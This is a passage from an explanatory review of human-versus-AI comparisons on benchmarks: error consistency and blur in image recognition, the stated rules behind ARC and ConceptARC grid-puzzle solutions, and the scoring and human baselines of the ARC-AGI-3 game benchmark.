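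Shape bias scores also depend on the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture around the object, while leaving its outline unchanged, raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. This suggests that the score doesn't measure only how well a network represents shape. Some of the improvement from 22 to 81 percent may therefore come from ignoring textured backgrounds rather than from a better grasp of shape.

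*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mainly on texture, and that using language to guide their training makes them rely more on shape.

### Which differences are larger than chance

Error consistency depends on individual pictures, so a few unusual results can change it a lot. In the model-vs-human data, four to six people typically saw the pictures at each strength of distortion, with 160 to 640 pictures to compare. The original results did not include a margin of error.

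Klein and colleagues estimated a confidence interval for the score by bootstrapping. They drew pictures at random from the real data, allowing repeats, until they had a sample of the original size, and then recalculated the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score would vary with a different selection of pictures, and the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. For a single pair of observers, the interval is about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks.

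Averaging over many people and distortions narrows the intervals, and the main finding that people's errors match other people's more closely than any network's errors do held up. But no network's interval was clearly separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking. The rank correlation between the original order and the resampled ones (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.88, so about 94 percent of pairs of networks kept their order. We can tell the top of the ranking from the bottom, but there is little support for a claim that one network is slightly more human-like than the next.

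The situation was worse on Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brains and behaviour of primates. On error consistency, one of its tests, any network ranked third to tenth could have been second.

The confidence intervals don't solve the problem of unequal accuracy. Two people usually have similar accuracies, but a person and a network often don't, which limits how high their score can be. Some of the human-machine gap would therefore appear even if the networks used the same methods as people, but with more or less success. For new experiments, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75 percent, no higher than 90 percent. The estimated score also tends to be too low when there are few pictures and accuracy is nearly perfect.

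### Why Imagen's mistakes looked human

Most image-recognition networks learn to label pictures, whereas generative models learn to produce them. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, used generative models to recognise objects. For two of their three models, they added noise to a test picture and had the model reconstruct it once for each possible class, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original as the model's answer.

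Google's image generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99 percent and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest anyone had reported. ViT-22B, a very large conventional network, had held the previous record of 0.26. The result interested vision scientists because of an idea from Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the 19th century that the brain works out what in the world probably caused the light reaching the eye. Doing so would require some internal model of how scenes produce images. If learning to generate pictures gave a machine human-like errors, that would hint that human vision works in a similar way.

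The results already gave reasons for doubt. Two other generative models, Stable Diffusion and Parti, scored 0.26 and 0.23, no better than the non-generative model CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and scored 0.28. Imagen also received much smaller pictures (64 by 64 pixels) than Parti (256 by 256) or Stable Diffusion (512 by 512), which Jaini and colleagues listed among the limitations of their comparison. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) argues more generally that the models compared in this kind of research usually differ in design, data and scale as well as in what they learned to do, so the cause of any human-like behaviour remains unclear.

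Jaini and colleagues found that Imagen was as good as people at recognising blurred pictures but poor at recognising pictures that kept only fine detail. They suspected that learning to remove noise during training might teach Imagen to ignore fine textures. They trained and tested a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 percent, but its error consistency with people fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.18. The noise could therefore explain Imagen's preference for shape, but not why its mistakes resemble people's.

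Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, proposed a simpler explanation. Imagen may have made human-like mistakes because its input pictures were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. Engineers call this low-pass filtering because it keeps coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) and removes fine ones (high spatial frequencies).

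They tested this on an openly available version of CLIP, which is not generative and normally takes 224-by-224-pixel pictures. In one test they shrank each picture to Imagen's size and enlarged it again. In another they blurred it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. They didn't retrain the model.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
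|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, normal pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Both methods made CLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's. The errors were most human-like when the blur had a width (standard deviation) of 2.5 pixels, and became less so with stronger blurring. Shape bias kept rising as the blur increased, because textures consist largely of fine detail, which blurring removes. Almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried also became more human-like with some blurring. A conventional ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80 percent with blurring, slightly more than the 78 percent that Jaini and colleagues got by retraining a similar network with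 noise.

The last row of the table shows a further check on whether blurring was the right change. Wolff and colleagues had a computer search for the filter that would make CLIP's errors most like people's. The search could have strengthened or weakened any range of detail, but the filter it found mostly kept the coarse patterns. The score of 0.38 probably overstates the similarity a little, because the filter had 12,544 adjustable values and the researchers fitted and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 pictures.

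These experiments show that an ordinary model can beat Imagen's score without generative training. They don't prove that generative training contributes nothing, because they altered CLIP's input and not Imagen's. Resolution is the better explanation because changing it alone produces the effect.

### What people can see in a fifth of a second

Blurring probably works because the people in the experiment didn't see the fine detail either. Vision scientists measure contrast sensitivity by finding the faintest contrast at which a person can still detect a pattern of stripes. People are less sensitive to the finest stripes because the optics of the eye blur them and the first stages of neural processing weaken them further. With long viewing, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, but their sensitivity shifts towards broad stripes when the pattern is flashed briefly.

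Wolff and colleagues used measurements from 1979 to calculate the human contrast sensitivity curve for a picture of the size used in the laboratory, shown for 200 milliseconds. They then found the blur that best matched this curve, giving more weight to coarse patterns because these dominate natural images. The best match had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that had made CLIP's errors most human-like. When they filtered the pictures with the human curve instead of a blur, CLIP scored 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

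The people and the networks had therefore received different information from the same files. On normal pictures, CLIP scored 0.15 below the human-human score of 0.43. Blurring reduced this gap by 0.09, so more than half of the apparent difference in how CLIP and people recognise objects came from a difference in test conditions. The remaining 0.06 could still reflect a real difference in method.

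This explanation applies to brief glimpses. With more time, people see finer detail and move their eyes around the picture, so the same blur might no longer help. Testing this would be difficult because people make fewer mistakes with more time, and many of the remaining ones come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand. Wolff and colleagues haven't tested whether blurring makes a network's internal activity more like the brain's.

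Blurring can also be part of a network's training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how human vision develops and leads networks to rely on shape. But the gains in the table needed no training, so they can't come from CLIP learning anything new about shape.

### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

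An average over 17 sets of pictures hides large differences between them. It is also hard to compare one distortion with another. A blur of 5 pixels and a contrast of 5 percent aren't on the same scale, and one may be trivial for people while the other makes the picture unrecognisable. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the human answers from model-vs-human to put 65 combinations of distortion and strength on one scale:

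difficulty score = (L(distorted) − L(undistorted)) / s(undistorted)

Here L is people's average accuracy in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and s is the standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted pictures. Log-odds spread out accuracies near 100 percent, where a small drop can mean twice as many mistakes. In a made-up example, people average log-odds of 3 on undistorted pictures (about 95 percent correct), with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a blur lowers the average to 1 (about 73 percent), its difficulty score is (1 − 3) / 0.5 = −4. Any other distortion that scores −4 is about as hard for people.

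A statistical clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups. In the easiest, people did about as well as on undistorted pictures. The next two were moderately and severely difficult. In the hardest, people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues left this group out when ranking the models, because people's errors differed too much from one person to the next to compare with a model's errors.

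To rank the models, they combined error consistency with a second measure, which counts how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong class. They then divided each model's result by the human-human result for the same condition. The ranking changed with difficulty:

| Type of model | Moderately difficult pictures | Severely difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, such as CLIP | among the most human-like | among the most human-like |
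| Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 | among the most human-like | least human-like |
| Vision transformers | least human-like | among the most human-like |

Convolutional networks build their answer from small neighbouring patches, while vision transformers can relate distant parts of a picture from the start. Under severe blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell to nearly zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave both shape and texture partly intact, so a network that relies on texture can still fail on many of the same pictures as people. Severe distortions destroy the texture, and the network's errors then stop matching people's. If so, the match on mildly distorted pictures is partly a coincidence.

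No model came close to the human-human level across either range. The order of the model types is less certain, because only four people judged each condition and few conditions fell into the severe range. Comparing families of models is safer than comparing two models ranked next to each other, but every comparison relies on the same few people.

### Accuracy against similarity

As networks overtook people in accuracy, their mistakes stopped becoming more human-like. In the 2021 data, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks made more human-like errors on the five sets of pictures where people were still more accurate than networks. On the other 12 sets, where networks had overtaken people, the more accurate networks' errors were no more human-like.

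Other measures show a similar pattern. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), networks with human-level accuracy on ImageNet have become worse models of the primate visual system. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a trade-off between accuracy and using the same parts of a picture as people do, but finds that networks can avoid it if their training includes data on which parts people use.

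Some of the trade-off with error consistency is arithmetic, because an observer who makes few mistakes can't share many of them. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency that any model could achieve on the model-vs-human pictures. For each condition, they ranked the pictures roughly by how many people had recognised them. They then imagined a model that is right on the easiest pictures and wrong on all the rest, and tried every cutoff. The highest error consistency, averaged over all the distortions, was 0.674, and it required an accuracy of about 0.67.

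A model can score 0.674 with people, even though people score only 0.43 with each other, if it makes the mistakes people share but not the ones particular to each person. Suppose three people look at ten pictures. All of them miss pictures 1 and 2, and each also misses one that the other two recognise. Any two of these people agree on eight pictures, which gives an error consistency of 0.52. A model that misses only pictures 1 and 2 agrees with each person on nine, which gives 0.74.

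Blurring may have helped partly by bringing CLIP's accuracy closer to people's, since it lowered that accuracy from 78 percent to the human average of 72. Wolff and colleagues found that versions of CLIP tend to have their highest error consistency when they are about as accurate as people. But the overall drop is too small to explain much, because two observers with accuracies of 78 and 72 percent can still have an error consistency of up to 0.84, far above CLIP's original 0.28. The accuracy gap may be larger for particular distortions.

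Current models are so far below the limit that a new one could be both more accurate and more human-like. In a test of grouping separate visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that 34 of 45 models were more accurate than people. Thirty of the 34 had lower error consistency with people than people had with each other, but the other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached the level between people.

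Wolff and colleagues think the trade-off is not only a result of arithmetic. In their view, a machine that is much better than people must be using features of the picture that people don't use, so its behaviour will generally differ from theirs. Error consistency can't test this when accuracy is nearly perfect, because the highest possible score on these pictures falls steadily above an accuracy of about 0.67. A machine that recognised every picture would score 0, the same as a machine whose mistakes were unrelated to people's.

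## Inferring rules in grid puzzles

Grid puzzles test the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, whereas recognising a blurred bear depends on having seen bears before. As with the distorted pictures, people and AI systems have often received the same puzzle in different forms, and the form greatly affects the results.

### How the puzzles work

The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

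Chollet wanted the puzzles to need no schooling, only ideas that people seem to have from very early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He argued that this would make it fair to compare the general intelligence of people and machines. The collection is now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder successors have followed, including the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

For years, ARC was hard for machines. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 percent of the private test puzzles. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76 percent of another set of 100 puzzles, or 88 percent with more computation. People had averaged 64 percent on a public set.

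ARC puzzles often combine several ideas, so a wrong answer doesn't show which idea the solver missed. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell released ConceptARC, in which each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, or counting. Each concept has ten sets of examples with three test grids each, for a total of 480 puzzles. The designers meant them to be easy for people.

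### Performance and competence

A high score on such puzzles shows performance, but researchers usually want to know about competence, the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that AI researchers should distinguish performance from competence the way child and animal psychologists do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers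 therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or adapting the task to each. Wolff and colleagues gave a machine a human limit when they blurred CLIP's pictures to match human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine's limit by making them choose from a few of a network's own labels. They showed people patterns of visual noise that the network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Nobody would come up with that label unprompted, but people picked the network's answer more often than expected by chance.

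Some differences survive this treatment. Firestone's example was the same-different problems, though Funke and colleagues got a deeper network to learn them.

Most of these examples involve a low score that hides an ability, but a high score can also hide the lack of one.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of error. They gave the ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the finished grid and the rule in words. The text version, the format used in nearly all ARC evaluations, presented each grid as a block of numbers from 0 to 9 that stood for colours. In the image version, the models saw the coloured grids. In some runs, they could also write and execute Python code.

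The human answers came from the 2023 study of ConceptARC. Its participants, recruited online, saw images and filled in their answers with a grid editor. The table gives the percentage of correct grids on a single attempt, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
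| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73 | not tested |

By these scores, o3 did slightly better than people on text and very poorly on images. Some of Claude's errors were only in formatting. It often misplaced brackets or commas, and it would have scored 72.5 percent instead of 60.2 if the researchers had accepted other formats.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

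In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear from a group of coloured objects. A participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the number that represented each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations only by coincidence, and the colour numbers are arbitrary. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the demonstrations.

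A made-up example shows how the two rules can give different answers. Suppose a demonstration has three shapes of 4, 9 and 5 cells, from top to bottom. The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, and Gemini's removes the two smallest, so both leave the 9-cell shape. If the shapes in the test grid have 9, 4 and 5 cells, the intended rule leaves the 4-cell shape and Gemini's leaves the 9-cell one. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule produced a wrong grid.

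An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a line. Claude found the colours that appeared least often, sorted their numbers and took the second smallest. This happened to be the middle colour, so the answer counted as correct. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That worked for every test grid, but it would fail on a grid with a denser shape at the bottom.

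### Where scores and rules disagreed

Beger and colleagues classified the rules from the runs with Python. The next table gives the percentage of rules in each class, for only the puzzles that each solver got right.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
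| o3, images | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| People, images | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

With text, more than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one. When o3 got the grid wrong, 52.1 percent of its rules were unintended and 9.4 percent were intended.

Combining solved and unsolved puzzles gives the share of all 480 on which a model stated the intended rule.

| Model | Correct grids, text (%) | Intended rules, text (%) | Correct grids, images (%) | Intended rules, images (%) |
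|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When the puzzles were presented as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had grasped the intended rule, by 18 and 14 points. This was not true of Claude, which found the intended rule about as often as o3 but was worse at producing the correct grid. When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated the competence of all three models. Gemini, for example, gave the intended rule for about four times as many puzzles as it solved.

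The models often failed with images because they misread the grids. They got the dimensions wrong, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49 percent of o3's answers, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 by letting it read the cells with image-processing software. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also reports that models misread images, often confusing a cell with its neighbours in a 20-by-20 grid.

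Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning on three similar sets of puzzles. They had a model describe each picture in words, one at a time so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle using the descriptions. This worked much better than solving it from the pictures alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80 percent of the failures to misperception.

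However, the instructions for the descriptions told the model to look for features that people notice, such as objects and their shapes. Chollet counted the idea of an object among the abilities that ARC was supposed to test, so the descriptions may have given the model part of what it was supposed to work out itself. By contrast, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that leaving language out of ARC to be fair to people may be unfair to language models, because human vision has evolved over 500 million years.

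The poor image scores do show a capability gap, but mainly in seeing, since these models often couldn't read grids that people could. Someone looking only at the scores would have greatly overestimated the gap in finding rules.

### How far to trust the stated rules

A model might solve a puzzle one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it gave as its answer. The two matched in more than 90 percent of cases for every model, with both text and images. The stated rules were therefore rarely unrelated to the answers, but a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule, because it could have found the answer first and then written a rule to fit it.

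The rules also varied from run to run. The researchers gave 48 of the puzzles to each model three times, as text and without Python. The rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56 percent of the puzzles, although the overall share of each class barely changed. A single unintended rule is therefore weak evidence that a model always solves that puzzle the same way.

Another way to test competence is to ask a solver to use the rule in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models this way on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles but passed all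 five extra tests on only 21 to 58 percent.

Part of that drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The study also didn't give the five tests to people, so the drop isn't yet evidence of a capability gap.

*PotARCin* also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but failed another test. The wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21 percent of the time, which is expected because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. Still, the models often failed to apply rules they could state correctly, so judging a model by the rule it states may also overestimate its competence.

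### Who decides which rule was intended

The raters compared each rule with the one ConceptARC's designers had written. When four raters independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8 percent on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. That is high enough to support conclusions about large differences between groups, but not about differences of a few points.

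Agreement between raters doesn't settle whether the designers' rule is the only reasonable one. In one ARC puzzle, every demonstration is a 3-by-3 grid in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. Two teams wrote programs to generate more examples. One team kept the grids at 3 by 3, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the demonstrations. When *PotARCin* checked the models' programs against the broader versions of the puzzles, only about 3 percent passed, which reflects the choice of test more than the models.

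There is some evidence that the intended rules in ConceptARC are natural ones. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles, and the three models together did so for 454 across all their runs with text. The models could therefore find most of the intended rules, but each model found them less reliably. Beger and colleagues don't call the other rules wrong, and it is a separate question whether a method that people wouldn't use is a fault.

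### Numbers for models and pictures for people

People in the human experiment could not have sorted the shapes by colour number, because they never saw any numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw the numbers, and say that nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues point out that a puzzle is far harder for people when it is written as numbers. The difference between o3's rules and people's could therefore come partly from the format.

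In its two runs with images but no Python, o3 solved only 59 puzzles in total and gave unintended rules for 4 of them, or 7 percent (another 14 rules were incorrect). With images, Python and medium effort, it solved 140 and gave unintended rules for 27, or 19 percent, about the same as with text. Python lets a model turn an image into numbers, so the difference could be explained by numbers encouraging shortcuts. But the 59 puzzles were probably easier, and the counts are small.

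Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent. The researchers think the model had overfitted to the usual digits because it had trained on ARC puzzles. It might also be less practised at reading grids of punctuation marks. Either way, some of the model's accuracy depended on the digits, which a person who understood the coloured puzzle would not need. GPT-5.2 still solved nearly two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols.

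### The missing human rules

The 2023 study recorded people's rules only for puzzles they had solved, which leaves out 27 percent of the human answers. On the puzzles o3 failed with text, half its rules were unintended, and people may also have found unintended rules on the puzzles they failed.

Even for solved puzzles, the raters couldn't classify 18.8 percent of the human rules because they were missing or unclear. The published figures for unintended or incorrect rules are about 7 percent for people and 27 percent for o3. If the unclassifiable rules resembled the others, the human figure would be 9 percent. If all of them missed the intended idea, it would be 26 percent, just below o3's figure and above Claude's 19 percent. That is unlikely, so the difference between people and o3 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

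The wrong grids people produce can fill in part of what is missing. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and recorded every change they made to the grid. The researchers call this collection CogARC. Each person had up to three attempts per puzzle. A supervised group of 40 solved 90 percent of the puzzles on average, and an online group of 220 solved 80 percent, after the researchers excluded people who solved ten or fewer. In the online group, the share who succeeded on the first attempt ranged from 12 percent on the hardest puzzle to 98 percent on the easiest.

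Many people submitted identical wrong grids, even though there were enough cells and colours to go wrong in countless ways. In a puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer on their first attempt, while 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. In another, the rule was to turn any group of fewer than three connected cells green. Most people who gave one of the two common wrong answers took about as few unnecessary steps as those who got it right. They seem to have been confidently applying a mistaken rule, not guessing or losing track.

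Models have trouble spotting human errors of this kind, in which a plausible but wrong rule leaves most of the grid looking right. When *PotARCin* asked models to tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, the three proprietary models missed people's real mistakes on ARC-AGI-1 more often than any computer-made error. On 50 newly written puzzles, the five models accepted 47 to 71 percent of the human-made errors, some of which the puzzle writers had devised on purpose.

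Puzzles also seem to be hard for people and models for different reasons. In CogARC, difficulty for people rose with the complexity of the rule but had almost no relation to the size of the grid or the number of cells to change. Models seem to have extra trouble with large answers. When o3 received ConceptARC's puzzles as text and could use Python, it solved 80 percent of the counting puzzles, which often have a tiny output grid, while people solved 61 percent. On puzzles about removing stray cells, where the solver must reproduce the rest of the grid, o3 solved 47 percent and people solved 89 percent. Some of that difference may come from copying errors, which are failures of performance rather than understanding.

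### New puzzles with ten tests each

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them and an action such as recolouring or moving them. The program generated 1,600 tasks, 100 for each concept, with three examples and ten test grids per task. The researchers checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts identified them for 97 percent of the tasks.

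The researchers gave the tasks as text to eight reasoning models that anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the test grids, followed by Google's Gemma-4-31B with 58.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4 percent. Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93 percent of the tasks, but all ten in only 23 percent.

If Qwen had an independent 63.5 percent chance of solving each grid, it would complete about 1 percent of the tasks. It completes far more, so its successes cluster in certain tasks, as they would if it had found a rule that works for some tasks but not others. But a solver that fails one grid in ten may still know the rule. Someone who knew every rule but had an independent 10 percent chance of a mistake on each grid would complete only 35 percent of the tasks. Mondorf and colleagues compare models only with one another, so we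 don't know how many tasks a careful person would complete.

Qwen did best on finding the centre (83 percent) and extending a line to a boundary (81 percent), and worst on counting (33 percent) and judging same and different (36 percent). Counting had been one of o3's strengths on the original puzzles, though its high score didn't show a general grasp of number. The new tasks usually require the solver to draw the count as coloured bars over the input grid, and the researchers suggest that this format may be harder or less familiar. If so, Qwen's low score doesn't show that it can't count.

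The number of examples also mattered, at least for VARC, a small network that the researchers trained only on these tasks. It solved 17.6 percent of the test grids with three examples per task and 77.4 percent with 24. With 24 examples it also completed 58 percent of the tasks, more than any of the large models had completed with three. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a new skill from limited experience, and by that standard needing eight times as many examples is a serious weakness.

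Mondorf and colleagues also examined the activity inside Qwen after it had read the three examples. They measured how often a task's activity was more similar to that of another task of the same kind than to that of a task of a different kind, where chance would give 50 percent. In one of the later layers, the figure was 73 percent for tasks that shared an action, such as removing or recolouring objects, and 64.5 percent for tasks that shared a ConceptARC concept. The result for actions barely changed when they compared only tasks that looked alike. Qwen therefore seems to form abstractions that carry over between puzzles, though these match what happens to the objects more closely than they match the concepts the designers used to sort the puzzles. The researchers haven't yet altered this activity to test whether the model's answers depend on it.

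## Learning unfamiliar games

The examples in a grid puzzle contain everything needed to find the rule, but a player in an unfamiliar game has to gather evidence by trying things out. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with short video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026, when the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one version of the test and 99.9 percent in another.

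### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A game has at least six levels, and the player must finish each one to reach the next. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

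The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Players have to work this out for themselves. AI models are told only that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to reply.

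Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private and harder, and the Foundation uses 55 of them to score companies' models. The scores below come from those 55 unless described as public.

### What "100 percent solvable" means

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each person had 90 minutes and tried about nine games, with one attempt at each. They received at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished.

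These people tried 414 candidate games. About ten people played each one, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the Foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that every game it kept passed this test. It doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. A game that only one person in ten can solve would still have a 26 percent chance of passing with ten players.

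ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. Across all the public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The share is probably lower for the private games, which are harder.

### Counting actions

The benchmark also measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to finish a level on first meeting it, compared with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. For each level,

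level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25 percent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. The paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would make the maximum score 132 percent, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115 percent.

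The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48 percent. A system that finishes every level but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25 percent. The Foundation also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, mainly to save money. People had a time limit instead.

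### Best player, median player or any player

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player among those who had finished the level, and raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 percent. One reason was that, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of actions, however well the person played afterwards.

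To see what difference the baseline makes, suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and a model takes 48.

| Standard of comparison | Baseline actions | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 20 | 17% |
| Second-best player | 24 | 25% |
| Median player | 30 | 39% |
| Anyone who finishes | none | 100% |

The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. It had no effect on levels that only two or three people finished, because the second-best player on those levels was also the median. When the number of players is even, ARC Prize counts the slower of the two middle players as the median. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight.

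Even the median baseline is demanding, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In *momom2's shortform*, the LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked the measure to suit the result. Using the published graphs, momom2 estimated the average person's score at 40 to 80 percent. OpenAI later used the gameplay logs to estimate 48 percent for the public games. A fairer statement of the original gap would therefore be about 50 percent for people and under 1 percent for AI, which is still an enormous difference.

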